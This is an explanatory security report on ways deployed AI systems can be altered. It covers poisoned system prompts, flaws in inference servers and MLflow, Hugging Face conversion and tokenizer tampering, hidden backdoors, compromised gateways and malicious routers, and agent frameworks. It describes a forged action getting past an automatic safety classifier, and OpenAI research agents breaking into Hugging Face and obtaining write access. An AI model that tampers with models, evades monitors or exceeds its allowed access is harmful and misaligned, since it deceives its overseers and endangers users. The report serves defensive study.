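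Guo and Cai define the attack formally. Let *s* be the original system prompt, *s′* the altered one, and *f(s, x)* the model's output when a user sends the message *x*. The change counts as poisoning if *f(s′, x)* ≠ *f(s, x)* for every *x* in some set of user messages. The set may contain a single message, and models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the definition can't distinguish an attack from a harmless edit.

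Guo and Cai's experiments are more informative. They altered the system prompts of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on five tasks that included spotting spam, finding flaws in code and comparing decimal numbers. Plain false instructions worked on every model and every task. For instance, models told that a piece of code had no vulnerabilities missed one they had previously found. Adding examples with faulty reasoning was less reliable, and a smaller reasoning model mostly resisted it. Guo and Cai rate each attack as highly, partly or not effective without giving success rates, and the models are now old. But nothing in these instructions is obviously dangerous, so there is little reason to expect training models to refuse harmful requests to prevent these attacks.

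False medical advice is a clearer harm, yet most models in one experiment gave it when told to. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, gave five models system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly and in an authoritative, scientific tone. Each model answered ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 8 of its 20 answers.

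Models also differed widely on HumaneBench, a test from the Silicon Valley collective Building Humane Technology. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the test gave 15 models 800 prompts on topics such as body image and unhealthy attachment. ForkLog reports that ten of the models became harmful when told to disregard humane principles. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not.

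Models can learn this resistance in training, but a training mistake can leave them without it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Opus 4 almost always complied in tests where a system prompt told them to act as a medical advice app and help sell sham products. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts, though it didn't think this was the sole cause. After several corrections, the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

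Smaller lies are still a problem in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. It reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert falsehoods, if it judges them to be low in harm. The model can judge harm only from what it can see, so a wrong repayment date might look trivial to the bank's assistant but cost a customer a great deal.

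An intruder could also weaken a system by deleting safety instructions from its prompt, which would give the model no harmful order to refuse. The same system card says that the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported a similar effect for Claude Opus 5. These results fit OpenAI's finding, described earlier, that its models attempted far fewer break-ins when they ran with ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software.

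The largest effect comes from a sentence that an operator might add to a system prompt for good reasons. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios in ten fields, including finance and healthcare. Each describes three harmful actions that have already taken place, then offers two safe and two unsafe next steps. The experiment ran all 17 models on every scenario twice, first with a neutral system prompt and then with the same prompt plus one sentence telling them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for six of the models.

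| Model | Neutral prompt | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |

Within the Claude and GPT-5 families, the extra sentence affected the most capable models most and the smallest ones least, perhaps because stronger models follow instructions more faithfully. Rodríguez Salgado also shuffled the answer options for five models. This barely changed the results with the extra sentence, but Gemini's figure under the neutral prompt fell from 76% to 47%, so part of the original figure came from the position of the answers.

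The sentence had little effect by itself, and no model chose an unsafe step in more than 8% of scenarios when the earlier actions were all safe. One harmful earlier action was enough to change Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's choices, whereas GPT-5.5 still chose safely almost every time after one but chose unsafely in 76% of scenarios after two. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh would therefore be less exposed than an agent that works from a long record of earlier actions. Deployed agents might also do better than these results suggest, because the test used written scenarios rather than real tools and Rodríguez Salgado switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever possible.

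A prompt may even change some models as deeply as retraining does. In *PersonaScope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured how fully models take on an assigned character. On GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which readily accept such roles, a two-sentence system prompt worked at least as well as fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the weights). A commenter on their post was sceptical, citing other research in which fine-tuned characters differed considerably from prompted ones when users tried to break them. Even if the result holds only for models that readily accept roles, an intruder may have little need to alter their weights to change how they behave.

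## Could a flaw change the weights, or swap the model being served?

Several disclosed flaws in inference servers and experiment trackers give an attacker enough access to try to alter a model's weights or make the server load a different model. Either change would be harder to catch than a forged system prompt, because nobody can check weights by reading them. There is no publicly known case of anyone using such a flaw to change a deployed model covertly.

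### Four points where a model can change

| Change | Access an intruder needs | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weight file | Write access to the disk or cloud storage that holds it, perhaps through the experiment tracker | When an inference server next loads the model |
| Redirect the registry entry for the approved version | Write access to the registry's database, or use of its functions | When a server or release process next looks up the approved version |
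| Edit a file that comes with the weights | Write access to the model's folder or to a server's cached copy | When a server next loads the file |
| Alter the running server | Remote code execution, or use of the server's model-management functions | At once, but usually only until a restart |

Redirecting the registry entry probably takes the least skill. The intruder doesn't have to build a model, because the entry can point to an older version that the bank withdrew, perhaps after it failed a safety test. The weight files don't change, so checking only the files wouldn't reveal the swap.

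The files that come with the weights also affect what the model does. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model works with and converts its output back into text. A chat template arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the single text the model reads. Some models also come with Python code that the server runs while loading them.

An intruder who controls the running server can change the copy of the weights in memory or rewrite the model's answers before they are sent. Either way, the file on disk still matches the approved version. Changing the weights may not require a flaw, because vLLM's function for updating them is among those its access key doesn't protect.

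What an attacker can change depends in large part on the permissions of the compromised software. An inference server only has to read the weights, so a careful operator gives it no right to overwrite the stored file. Someone who takes over that server can then change only what it holds in memory. An experiment tracker has to write model files, so a flaw there threatens the stored model more than an equally severe flaw in the inference server.

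### Flaws in inference servers

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws in Triton, an inference server that runs models from many machine-learning frameworks. The cloud security company reported them to NVIDIA in May 2025. Together, the flaws let an outsider with no account read and write the private memory of the component that runs Python models, and Wiz concluded that this could lead to full control of the server. Wiz lists manipulated responses among the possible results, along with stolen models and customer data. But it did not publish details of how memory access leads to full control, or an example of a changed response, so it is only an inference that the flaws could be used to change responses. SecurityWeek lists data tampering as a possible result of one of the three flaws, while the other two only leak information.

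A month after NVIDIA fixed those flaws, it disclosed another in the same component. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could run commands through the functions that control which models the server loads.

NVIDIA published a larger batch of flaws in May 2026. Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* counts six, including path traversal, whereas Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) counts eight. The worst is CVE-2026-24207, an authentication bypass. Its possible consequences include code execution and data tampering, according to *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. CISA judged that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control of the software. It knew of no exploitation, but it made that assessment on the day the record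 came out. "Data tampering" is weak evidence that attackers could alter models, because NVIDIA uses the phrase for quite different flaws and it could refer to any data on the server.

One of the most serious recent flaws in vLLM came from the general-purpose media libraries it uses to decode images and video. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-22778* explains that an outsider could combine an information leak in vLLM with a memory fault in one of those libraries to run code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker needs no login and no help from a user, and ends up with full control. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default vLLM installation has no authentication. Full control includes control of the model in memory, but none of these advisories describes anyone changing a model.

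Some models come with their own code, and vLLM has a setting that lets operators refuse to run it. GCVE's *GHSA-7972-PG2X-XR59* describes another flaw, in which vLLM ignored this setting in two places. Two earlier fixes for similar problems had missed both places. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, according to *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. An attacker could exploit it without breaking into the bank's network, by publishing a malicious model and getting the bank to load it. The attacker's code could then change anything the server can change.

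In 2024, Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own machine, fixed a path traversal flaw (CVE-2024-37032) in version 0.1.34. The flaw let an attacker write files outside the folder meant for models and, in some installations, run code. An attacker with that access could also overwrite a stored model, though this too is an inference.

### Flaws in MLflow

Of these flaws, CVE-2026-2651 comes closest to allowing a direct swap. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* describes a missing permission check on some of MLflow's upload functions, which let a user with only a low-privilege account overwrite another user's files. On a server that several teams share, a junior analyst's stolen password might have been enough to replace the model behind the bank's assistant.

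OSV lists "model supply chain poisoning" among the consequences, with code execution possible once somebody loads the altered model. Usually an attacker takes control of the server first and alters data afterwards. The step from this flaw to a swapped model is therefore short, though it is still an inference. OSV gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists a development build of 3.10.1 as affected, so operators would be wise to install a version later than both.

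Two other MLflow flaws gave outsiders control of the server or its files. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw that let an attacker run code without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2033* scores it 8.1, below the critical range, because the attack depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control. An older flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-417*, let an attacker overwrite any file on the server. It has the maximum score of 10. Either flaw would put the models at risk if the bank stored them on the same machine. If the models were in cloud storage, the intruder would also need the tracker's credentials for it, which someone running code on the tracker could probably find.

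CVE-2026-2614 is less relevant to model swaps than it looks. According to *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw let an outsider read files from an MLflow server, and the severity rating in GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* includes no loss of integrity. The flaw looks like a way to redirect the approved model because the outsider could create an entry in MLflow's model registry that pointed to a location the software should have rejected.

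| Flaw | Class | Severity | Fixed in | Alteration of a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws | Information leak and missing checks, with possible remote code execution | High for the worst | 25.07 | Inferred | Wiz, SecurityWeek |
| Triton, CVE-2026-24207 | Authentication bypass | 9.8 | 26.03 | Inferred | CIRCL, Action1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Remote code execution | Critical | 0.14.1 | Inferred | NVD, Red Hat |
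| vLLM, CVE-2026-27893 | Remote code execution by a malicious model | 8.8 | 0.18.0 | Inferred | OSV |
| MLflow, PYSEC-2026-417 | Overwriting of any file | 10.0 | 2.9.2 | Inferred | OSV |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2033 | Path traversal | 8.1 | 3.8.0rc0 | Inferred | GitLab |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2651 | Missing permission check | 9.0 | 3.10.0 | Inferred | OSV |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2614 | Path traversal, for reading only | 7.5 | 3.10.0 | Not a listed consequence | GitLab |

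### The Hugging Face conversion service

Replacing a model at its source would affect everyone who downloads it afterwards. In 2024, researchers found a way to attempt this through a service meant to make models safer.

Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a format that holds only the weights, to replace the unsafe pickle format, and offered a service to convert old models. An official bot then proposed the converted file to the model's owner. But the service had to load the old file to convert it, which ran any code the file contained.

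*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how HiddenLayer, an AI security company, built a malicious model and submitted it to the site's live conversion service. The model's code ran on the service, and the service's bot still proposed the conversion as usual. HiddenLayer inferred that an attacker could steal the bot's credentials and propose altered models to any project on the site, or tamper with every model that passed through the service, but it did neither itself. It tested whether a change would persist from one user to the next only in a replica it had built.

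Owners had little reason to suspect the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions by then. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, so it was normal for owners to receive proposals they hadn't asked for. One Google image model that included a change from the bot had about 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had compromised the model.

The weakness was documented almost a year before HiddenLayer published its findings in February 2024. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a March 2023 review of the safetensors software, reports that the conversion tool allowed arbitrary code execution, and the hosted service used the same code.

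HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing, so that Hugging Face could close the service or add safeguards. The best-documented later changes followed a separate breach, in which someone gained access to secrets stored in Spaces, the part of the site where the converter ran. Techzine reports that Hugging Face removed organisation-wide access tokens, improved its storage of secrets, and planned to replace its broad read-and-write tokens with more limited ones. These measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but they don't stop a malicious file from running code during conversion.

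### GRIEF and the wrong answers

All the attacks described so far require write access or control of a server. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that an ordinary customer could trigger with valid requests. They built GRIEF, a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds software many varied inputs to try to provoke faults.

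An inference server handles many users at once and saves time by keeping a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the server mixes up the cached results, one customer's request can corrupt another's answer. Testing requests one at a time would never reveal this, so GRIEF varies the timing and overlap of groups of requests. It sends a group to a live server, checks for delays, crashes and odd outputs, and uses the results to choose the next variation.

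Language models can give different answers to the same question for harmless reasons, so GRIEF replays each suspicious case with the usual randomness switched off. It finds the first token (a word or part of a word) where the replay differs from the original. If *y* is the original token, *y′* is the new one, and *L* is the log-probability the model assigns to each in the replay, the gap is:

Δ = *L*(*y′*) − *L*(*y*)

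GRIEF discards the case if *y* is still among the model's top candidates and Δ is below a small threshold, because the two tokens were nearly tied. A larger gap suggests that the server processed the request differently.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of two open-source inference servers, vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of which developers confirmed, but their breakdown by type adds up to only 13. Seven of the 13 affected the correctness of outputs, five in vLLM and two in SGLang, and developers confirmed all seven. Four others slowed the service for other users, and two crashed it or made it hang.

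To measure the effect of one vLLM fault, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model school mathematics problems alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the fault. In one example, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. It answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem was sent alone. With the trigger, it left out the 24 and answered 63 every time, with an equally fluent explanation. Another example is weaker evidence, because the model worked out the right answer, 20, but kept rechecking until it ran out of space, and the scoring program took the last number it had written, 40.

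The attacker in these experiments could not control what the wrong answer would be, so the attack is closer to sabotage than to subversion. Three unrelated trigger texts produced identical wrong answers, and the researchers don't assume that an attacker could choose a victim.

This fault may not exist. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), updated in August, marks it as disputed and notes that a proposed patch did not fix it. A third party suggests that vLLM was grouping requests that arrived together, which changes the order of some calculations and so the rounding. The harmless request didn't disturb the answers, which counts against this explanation. But if one request's data had leaked into another, the wrong answers should probably have varied with the trigger text, whereas rounding would depend more on the other request's size and timing than on its words. The changed answers are demonstrated,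 but their cause is unsettled, and the dispute covers only one of the seven correctness faults.

### Crude swaps and subtle changes

A crude swap is fairly easy once an intruder can write to the model store. If the bank runs an open model, the intruder can look for a public variant with its safety training removed. The variant will probably load without trouble because it has the same structure as the original. But it may also answer everyday questions differently, and staff testing it or customers using it could notice.

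Producing a model with a well-hidden backdoor takes much more work. The intruder needs a copy of the original, examples that teach the hidden behaviour, graphics processors to train on, and enough testing to be sure nothing else has changed. A web flaw only helps to deliver the finished file. The copy is free if the bank uses an open model, but the intruder must first steal a proprietary one.

Building the change into the model file by hand is also difficult. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a hidden addition to a model's computations that is triggered when the model writes a web address in a tool call, and redirects it. Designing it required detailed knowledge of how the model stores information from one token to the next.

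In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) redirected web addresses with a single edit to the tokenizer file, without changing the weights. Similar edits made a model replace a harmless command with a destructive one, or add a second tool call that sent passwords and keys to an outsider while the user's own request still worked as expected. The method works with three common model formats, and the change survives further training because fine-tuning normally keeps the same tokenizer.

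To tamper with a tokenizer, an intruder needs write access to its file or the cached copy, according to NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, which warns that the change could make a model read "deny" as "allow". The effect of such an edit has been demonstrated, but that an intruder could get write access through one of the flaws above is an inference. Chat templates could carry unwanted instructions in a similar way. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* surveyed templates in public model files and judged the differences between them to be matters of style or structure.

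So an attacker can sometimes change a model's behaviour subtly without changing its weights. Editing the tokenizer file is easier, but the file is text, so comparing it with the original exposes the edit immediately. Divyanshu is concerned that security checks tend to look for malicious code or altered weights and ignore this file.

### Why testing can miss altered weights

An operator with a trusted copy of the weights can detect any change to the stored files by comparing them with that copy, and model signing builds on the same idea. But a legitimate conversion to another format changes the whole file, as in the Hugging Face case, so the owner has to use a program to compare the numbers inside. Comparing stored files also misses a change made only in the server's memory. In these cases the operator may have to rely on testing how the model behaves.

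Testing is good at detecting crude swaps. Suppose the approved model answers 90% of the bank's test questions correctly and its replacement answers 80%. With 200 questions, the standard error of the approved model's score is about 2.1 percentage points, so a ten-point drop would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Rare misbehaviour is a different matter. Suppose an altered model misbehaves on one typical request in 100,000, and the bank tests it on 10,000 typical requests. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is:

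(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The altered model would pass testing nine times out of ten, then misbehave about ten times in its first million real requests. This estimate is optimistic for the bank because it assumes that the trigger sometimes appears by chance. An attacker could choose a long nonsense phrase that no customer would ever type, then type it themselves, and more tests of the same kind would hardly help to find it.

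Looking inside the model improves the odds of finding a problem. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. A bank that downloaded an open model would have the weights but probably not the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a bank would have no particular reason to look.

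### Has anyone done it?

The nearest publicly known case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's research agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through two ordinary code-execution flaws in the dataset-processing software, then collected credentials and moved into other internal systems. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that they reached a small number of source-code repositories and then obtained write permissions, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped.

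Hugging Face also found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It used slightly stronger wording for its own software, which it "verified clean". The difference in wording may mean little, but software packages are easier to verify than models. A company can rebuild a package from source code and compare the results, while retraining a model to check its weights the same way would be expensive.

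The absence of known cases is only modest evidence that alteration is rare. Most intruders have easier ways to make money, as Banerjee and Aarne argue, so real cases may well be few. But a careful alteration is also the kind of attack operators are least likely to discover, particularly in private models. Many people have earlier copies of a popular public model and could notice that a new download differs, whereas the only copies of a model the bank fine-tuned for itself may be on the servers the intruder controls.

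## What can a compromised gateway or agent framework change between the model and the user?

An intruder who controls an AI gateway can change what a system does without touching the weights or the stored system prompt. Every request and response passes through the gateway, so the intruder can edit the text on its way to the model or back. A bank with a compromised gateway could compare its weights and prompt with the approved versions and find no difference, even though its customers were receiving altered answers.

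### How text can change in transit

Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects each connection separately. The bank's application has one encrypted connection to the gateway, and the gateway has another to the model provider. The gateway decrypts the traffic between the two because it needs the plain text to do its job. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

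Providers could make substitution detectable by cryptographically signing each response. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that no provider protected responses all the way from the model to the customer's software.

| Text passing through the gateway | What an intruder could change | Possible effect at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | The system prompt, the customer's question or the choice of model | The model works under different rules, or a weaker model answers |
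| Answer to the customer | The wording | The customer sends money to the wrong account |
| Action that the model requests | The action or its details | The agent framework opens or changes the wrong record |
| Result of that action, on its way back to the model | The facts in it | The model gives a faithful summary of false information |

A false answer does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent framework normally carries out whatever action the response contains, so the damage depends on what its tools can do. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* treats coding agents, whose tools run on the developer's own machine with the developer's authority, as the most serious case.

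*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which an intermediary rewrote an aligned response after the model produced it and before the agent acted on it. In such a case, the model's safety tests are still accurate about the model, but they no longer describe the system people are using.

### The difference from prompt injection

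A prompt injection works only if the model follows the attacker's hidden instruction. Developers can train models to resist such instructions, and an injection that works on one model may fail on another.

An attacker who can edit responses at the gateway can replace a good answer after the model produces it, so better safety training gives almost no protection. Protection has to come from outside the model. For instance, an agent might ask a person to approve each action, or run its commands in a sandbox where they can do little damage.

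An agent usually sends the result of each action back to the model, which could conceivably detect that it never requested that action. But this message also goes through the gateway, so the intruder can edit it too.

An attacker must first get control of the gateway, whereas anyone who can publish a web page can attempt a prompt injection. An attack through the gateway is more reliable but harder to start, and ordinary web flaws matter because they make it easier to get that control.

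### The LiteLLM demonstration

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, published on 11 June 2026, shows both halves of such an attack. The security company found three flaws in LiteLLM that together let someone with a default low-privilege account become an administrator and run their own code on the server. They are CVE-2026-47101, an authorisation bypass; CVE-2026-47102, which let users raise their own privileges; and CVE-2026-40217, which let code escape a restricted environment. Another security firm, X41 D-Sec, had independently found another form of the third flaw. LiteLLM v1.83.14-stable is the first release that fixes all three.

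Obsidian then demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a compromised gateway. The agent was running in a mode where an automatic classifier, rather than the developer, approves each action. The developer typed only "hello", but the gateway gave the agent an action that the model had not chosen. The agent carried it out, and Obsidian gained control of the developer's machine. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Obsidian did not report attacks of this kind in the wild.

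The forged action also got past the automatic safety check. This is the most worrying part of the result for anyone who relies on monitors. The check was separate from the model, but it depended on information that went through the gateway, and a check is of little use if the same intruder can edit the information it receives. The demonstration covers one agent in one mode, and a developer who had to approve every command might have stopped the action.

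Severity scores for the separate flaws are a poor guide to their combined effect. Obsidian rates the whole chain at 9.9 out of 10, while VulnCheck, the security firm that assigned CVE-2026-47102, scores that flaw at 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. That score is rated high rather than critical, so an operator who patches critical flaws first would have left it for later.

Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February and says the release with the last fixes came out on 25 April, so operators had to wait about nine weeks for all the fixes. Anyone who holds the administrator key can still control a fully patched gateway, and according to The Hacker News, LiteLLM lets administrators run programs on the server by design.

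Other flaws in LiteLLM gave ordinary users similar power. One, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* and fixed in version 1.83.0, let any logged-in user change the gateway's configuration and then use that access to run their own code. Upgrading only to the version Obsidian recommends would also leave an operator exposed to a later flaw, CVE-2026-84377. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, explains that it let any authenticated user make the gateway send its provider keys anywhere they chose. This flaw allows theft rather than alteration, but it affects every final release published before 9 August 2026. Releases from 1.97.0 onwards are not listed as affected by it or by ten other flaws that a Python security database added in October.

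LiteLLM is an attractive target. In the same year, attackers exploited some of its other flaws, and someone published two malicious releases.

### What 428 routing services did to their customers' traffic

The bank runs its own gateway, but many developers point their coding agents at one run by a reseller or a free service. Researchers call these services routers. Developers use them because they are cheaper, because one key works for many models, or because a provider doesn't sell directly in their country. A router's owner can do everything an intruder on the bank's gateway could do, without breaking in.

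Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. The team is from the University of California, Santa Barbara, with collaborators from UC San Diego and two companies, according to VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. They bought access to 28 routers from Shopify stores and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free routers from public communities.

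According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account on each router and ran a coding agent through it in a closed test environment, with tasks that would normally involve running commands, installing packages and handling files. They carried out every action the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent then classified suspicious cases as harmless, possibly malicious or confirmed malicious.

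As bait, they also sent login credentials for Amazon's cloud service and a key to a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum through the routers. Any later use of either would show that somebody had copied it.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an action into one that an attacker controlled | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
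| Led to theft from the planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) altered responses, so changes in transit have been observed, unlike covert changes to a deployed model's weights. But the study does not show that the attackers used a software flaw. Someone testing a router from outside can't tell whether its owner, an intruder, or another router further along made the change.

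Requests can pass through several routers in a row. Crosley repeats an example from the paper in which a developer buys access from a reseller, who buys from a larger reseller, who uses the commercial service OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company hosting the model. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that the customer configures only the first router and can't normally see the rest. One dishonest router is enough to compromise the chain, and the others can't detect what it did.

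Two of the nine routers hid their behaviour. One altered nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when an agent was running without human approval on projects in either of two programming languages. A customer who tested either router briefly could easily have concluded that it was safe. These cases are small, real examples of a deployed system behaving differently from the one that was tested.

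### How far the router figures reach

The 2.1% applies to the routers in the study's sample, not to AI gateways in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The study left out services for large companies and those that require an invitation, and it didn't test LiteLLM or OpenRouter, which it mentions only as background. A bank that runs its own gateway or contracts with a large cloud company can't infer much about its own risk from the behaviour of free routers that strangers advertise online.

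The comparison between paid and free routers is also weak. The rates were 3.6% for paid routers (one of 28) and 2.0% for free ones (eight of 400), but 28 routers are too few to estimate the paid rate precisely. If the 28 had been a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%. The result still shows that paying for access doesn't guarantee safety.

The study probably undercounts alteration among the routers it did test. It counted only routers that turned an action into a command or software component under an attacker's control. It would not have counted a router that replaced an expensive model with a cheap one or changed the wording of an answer. Other routers may alter traffic only under conditions that the tests never met.

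The researchers also tested whether an honest router could put its users at risk, which is closer to the question of ordinary flaws. They set up decoy routers with known vulnerabilities or weak passwords across 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Crosley reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Outsiders then built the decoys into working services, and strangers' coding agents began sending traffic through them.

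The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens. They received 99 credentials and the traffic of 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could have changed the commands in any of those sessions, though they recorded only summary data. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran without asking anyone to approve its actions. The users had probably never heard of the decoys. A weak password on one router can therefore endanger people who don't know it handles their requests.

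Even a router without such a weakness can send strangers' traffic through someone else's account. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in online groups that router operators use, and other people ran 100 million tokens through it. Whoever controls a reused key may be able to read the conversations sent through it, although the provider's logs couldn't always show how the traffic had reached the key.

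Coding agents have little protection against altered responses. Liu and colleagues built a research router and connected four agents to it, including Codex and Claude Code. None checked whether a response was genuine, and every plainly altered action reached the agent in a form it could accept. The test measured only delivery, so a permission prompt or sandbox might still have blocked the action. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* also examines which actions agents carry out on realistic programming tasks. Vaughan (2026), in *Router-Side Injection*, reports that its four agents had a baseline defence rate of zero at all four levels of alteration.

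### Agent frameworks and their saved workflows

An attacker can also change what an agent does through the agent framework, which sits between the model and the tools. LangChain and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel are libraries that programmers use to build agents. Langflow and Flowise let people build agents by connecting boxes for the model, its instructions and its tools, then saving the result as a workflow. Anyone who can edit a saved workflow can change the agent's instructions, its tools and what it does first.

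The most direct case is a flaw in Langflow, which did not check who owned a workflow. According to OSV's entry for *CVE-2026-34046*, any logged-in user could read or delete another user's agent or modify its logic. The flaw applied even where the operator had switched on logins, and version 1.5.1 fixed it. The alteration of a live agent is inferred from the advisory, but the inference is short because the flaw let users change the agent's logic. Such a change would look like normal editing, and a security team searching the server for malicious software would find none.

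Before version 1.9.0, Langflow had the same kind of fault in several other functions, which let any logged-in user read, change or delete another user's data (OSV, *CVE-2026-33760*). One function in the same source file checked ownership correctly, so the developers knew how to write the check but had applied it unevenly.

Flowise had two comparable flaws. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42863* (2026), one let a logged-in user move a workflow into another workspace and change whether it was deployed and who could see it. In a company that reviews agents before release, someone might have used this flaw to deploy an unreviewed one. Version 3.1.2 fixed it.

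INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69258* (2026) describes the other Flowise flaw, which let someone without an account overwrite values that a public workflow used while running, including its chat history. A model treats the chat history as a record of what it and the user have said, so a false history can change its next answer. This attack is narrower than rewriting the saved workflow, and whether it could affect other people's conversations would depend on how the operator had built the agent. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.3.

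Some similar flaws let an attacker read or run an agent's workflow but not change it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56268* (2026) describes a Flowise function that gave anyone with a valid key for one workspace read-only access to workflows in other workspaces, including their system prompts. NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* describes a Langflow flaw that let a logged-in user run another user's workflow. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw an attacker exploit this ordinary flaw and then try to steal an agent's access keys by asking for them in a prompt injection.

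### When an intruder takes the whole server

Several better-known flaws give an attacker control of the server that runs the framework. The attacker could then change any workflow stored there and use the agent's credentials directly.

Langflow has had at least four such flaws. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* covers CVE-2026-33017, which allowed remote code execution without a login and had a severity score of 9.3. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) describes CVE-2025-34291, which could also give an outsider full control. Langflow fixed it in December 2025. The Stack reports on CVE-2026-5027, a path traversal flaw that let attackers write files to any location until version 1.9.0 fixed it. Field Effect describes CVE-2026-9198, an authentication bypass that attackers could combine with a code-execution flaw to get administrator access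 to versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

Attackers have been observed exploiting all four, but the claim that an intruder used one of them to rewrite an agent is still an inference. A thief can steal the credentials and use the tools without the agent, so changing the workflow makes more sense for an attacker who wants lasting influence over the agent's answers or wants a harmful action to look like the model's mistake.

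Attackers have also exploited Flowise through CVE-2025-59528, a code-execution flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* explains that another flaw, CVE-2026-40933, let an attacker take over a server by getting a logged-in user to import a malicious workflow file. Because people commonly share workflows, a request to import one may not seem odd. The flaw did not affect Flowise's own cloud service, and Vulners' *CVE-2026-40933 Flowise* lists 3.1.0 as the fixed version for other installations.

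### Flaws that begin with a prompt

In some frameworks, an attacker has to manipulate the model only once and doesn't need it after that. Microsoft (2026) found that a single prompt to an agent built with Semantic Kernel could start a program on the computer running the agent, and demonstrated this by opening the calculator. The attack used prompt injection, but it worked because the code that handled the model's output had an ordinary flaw that let outside text run as a program.

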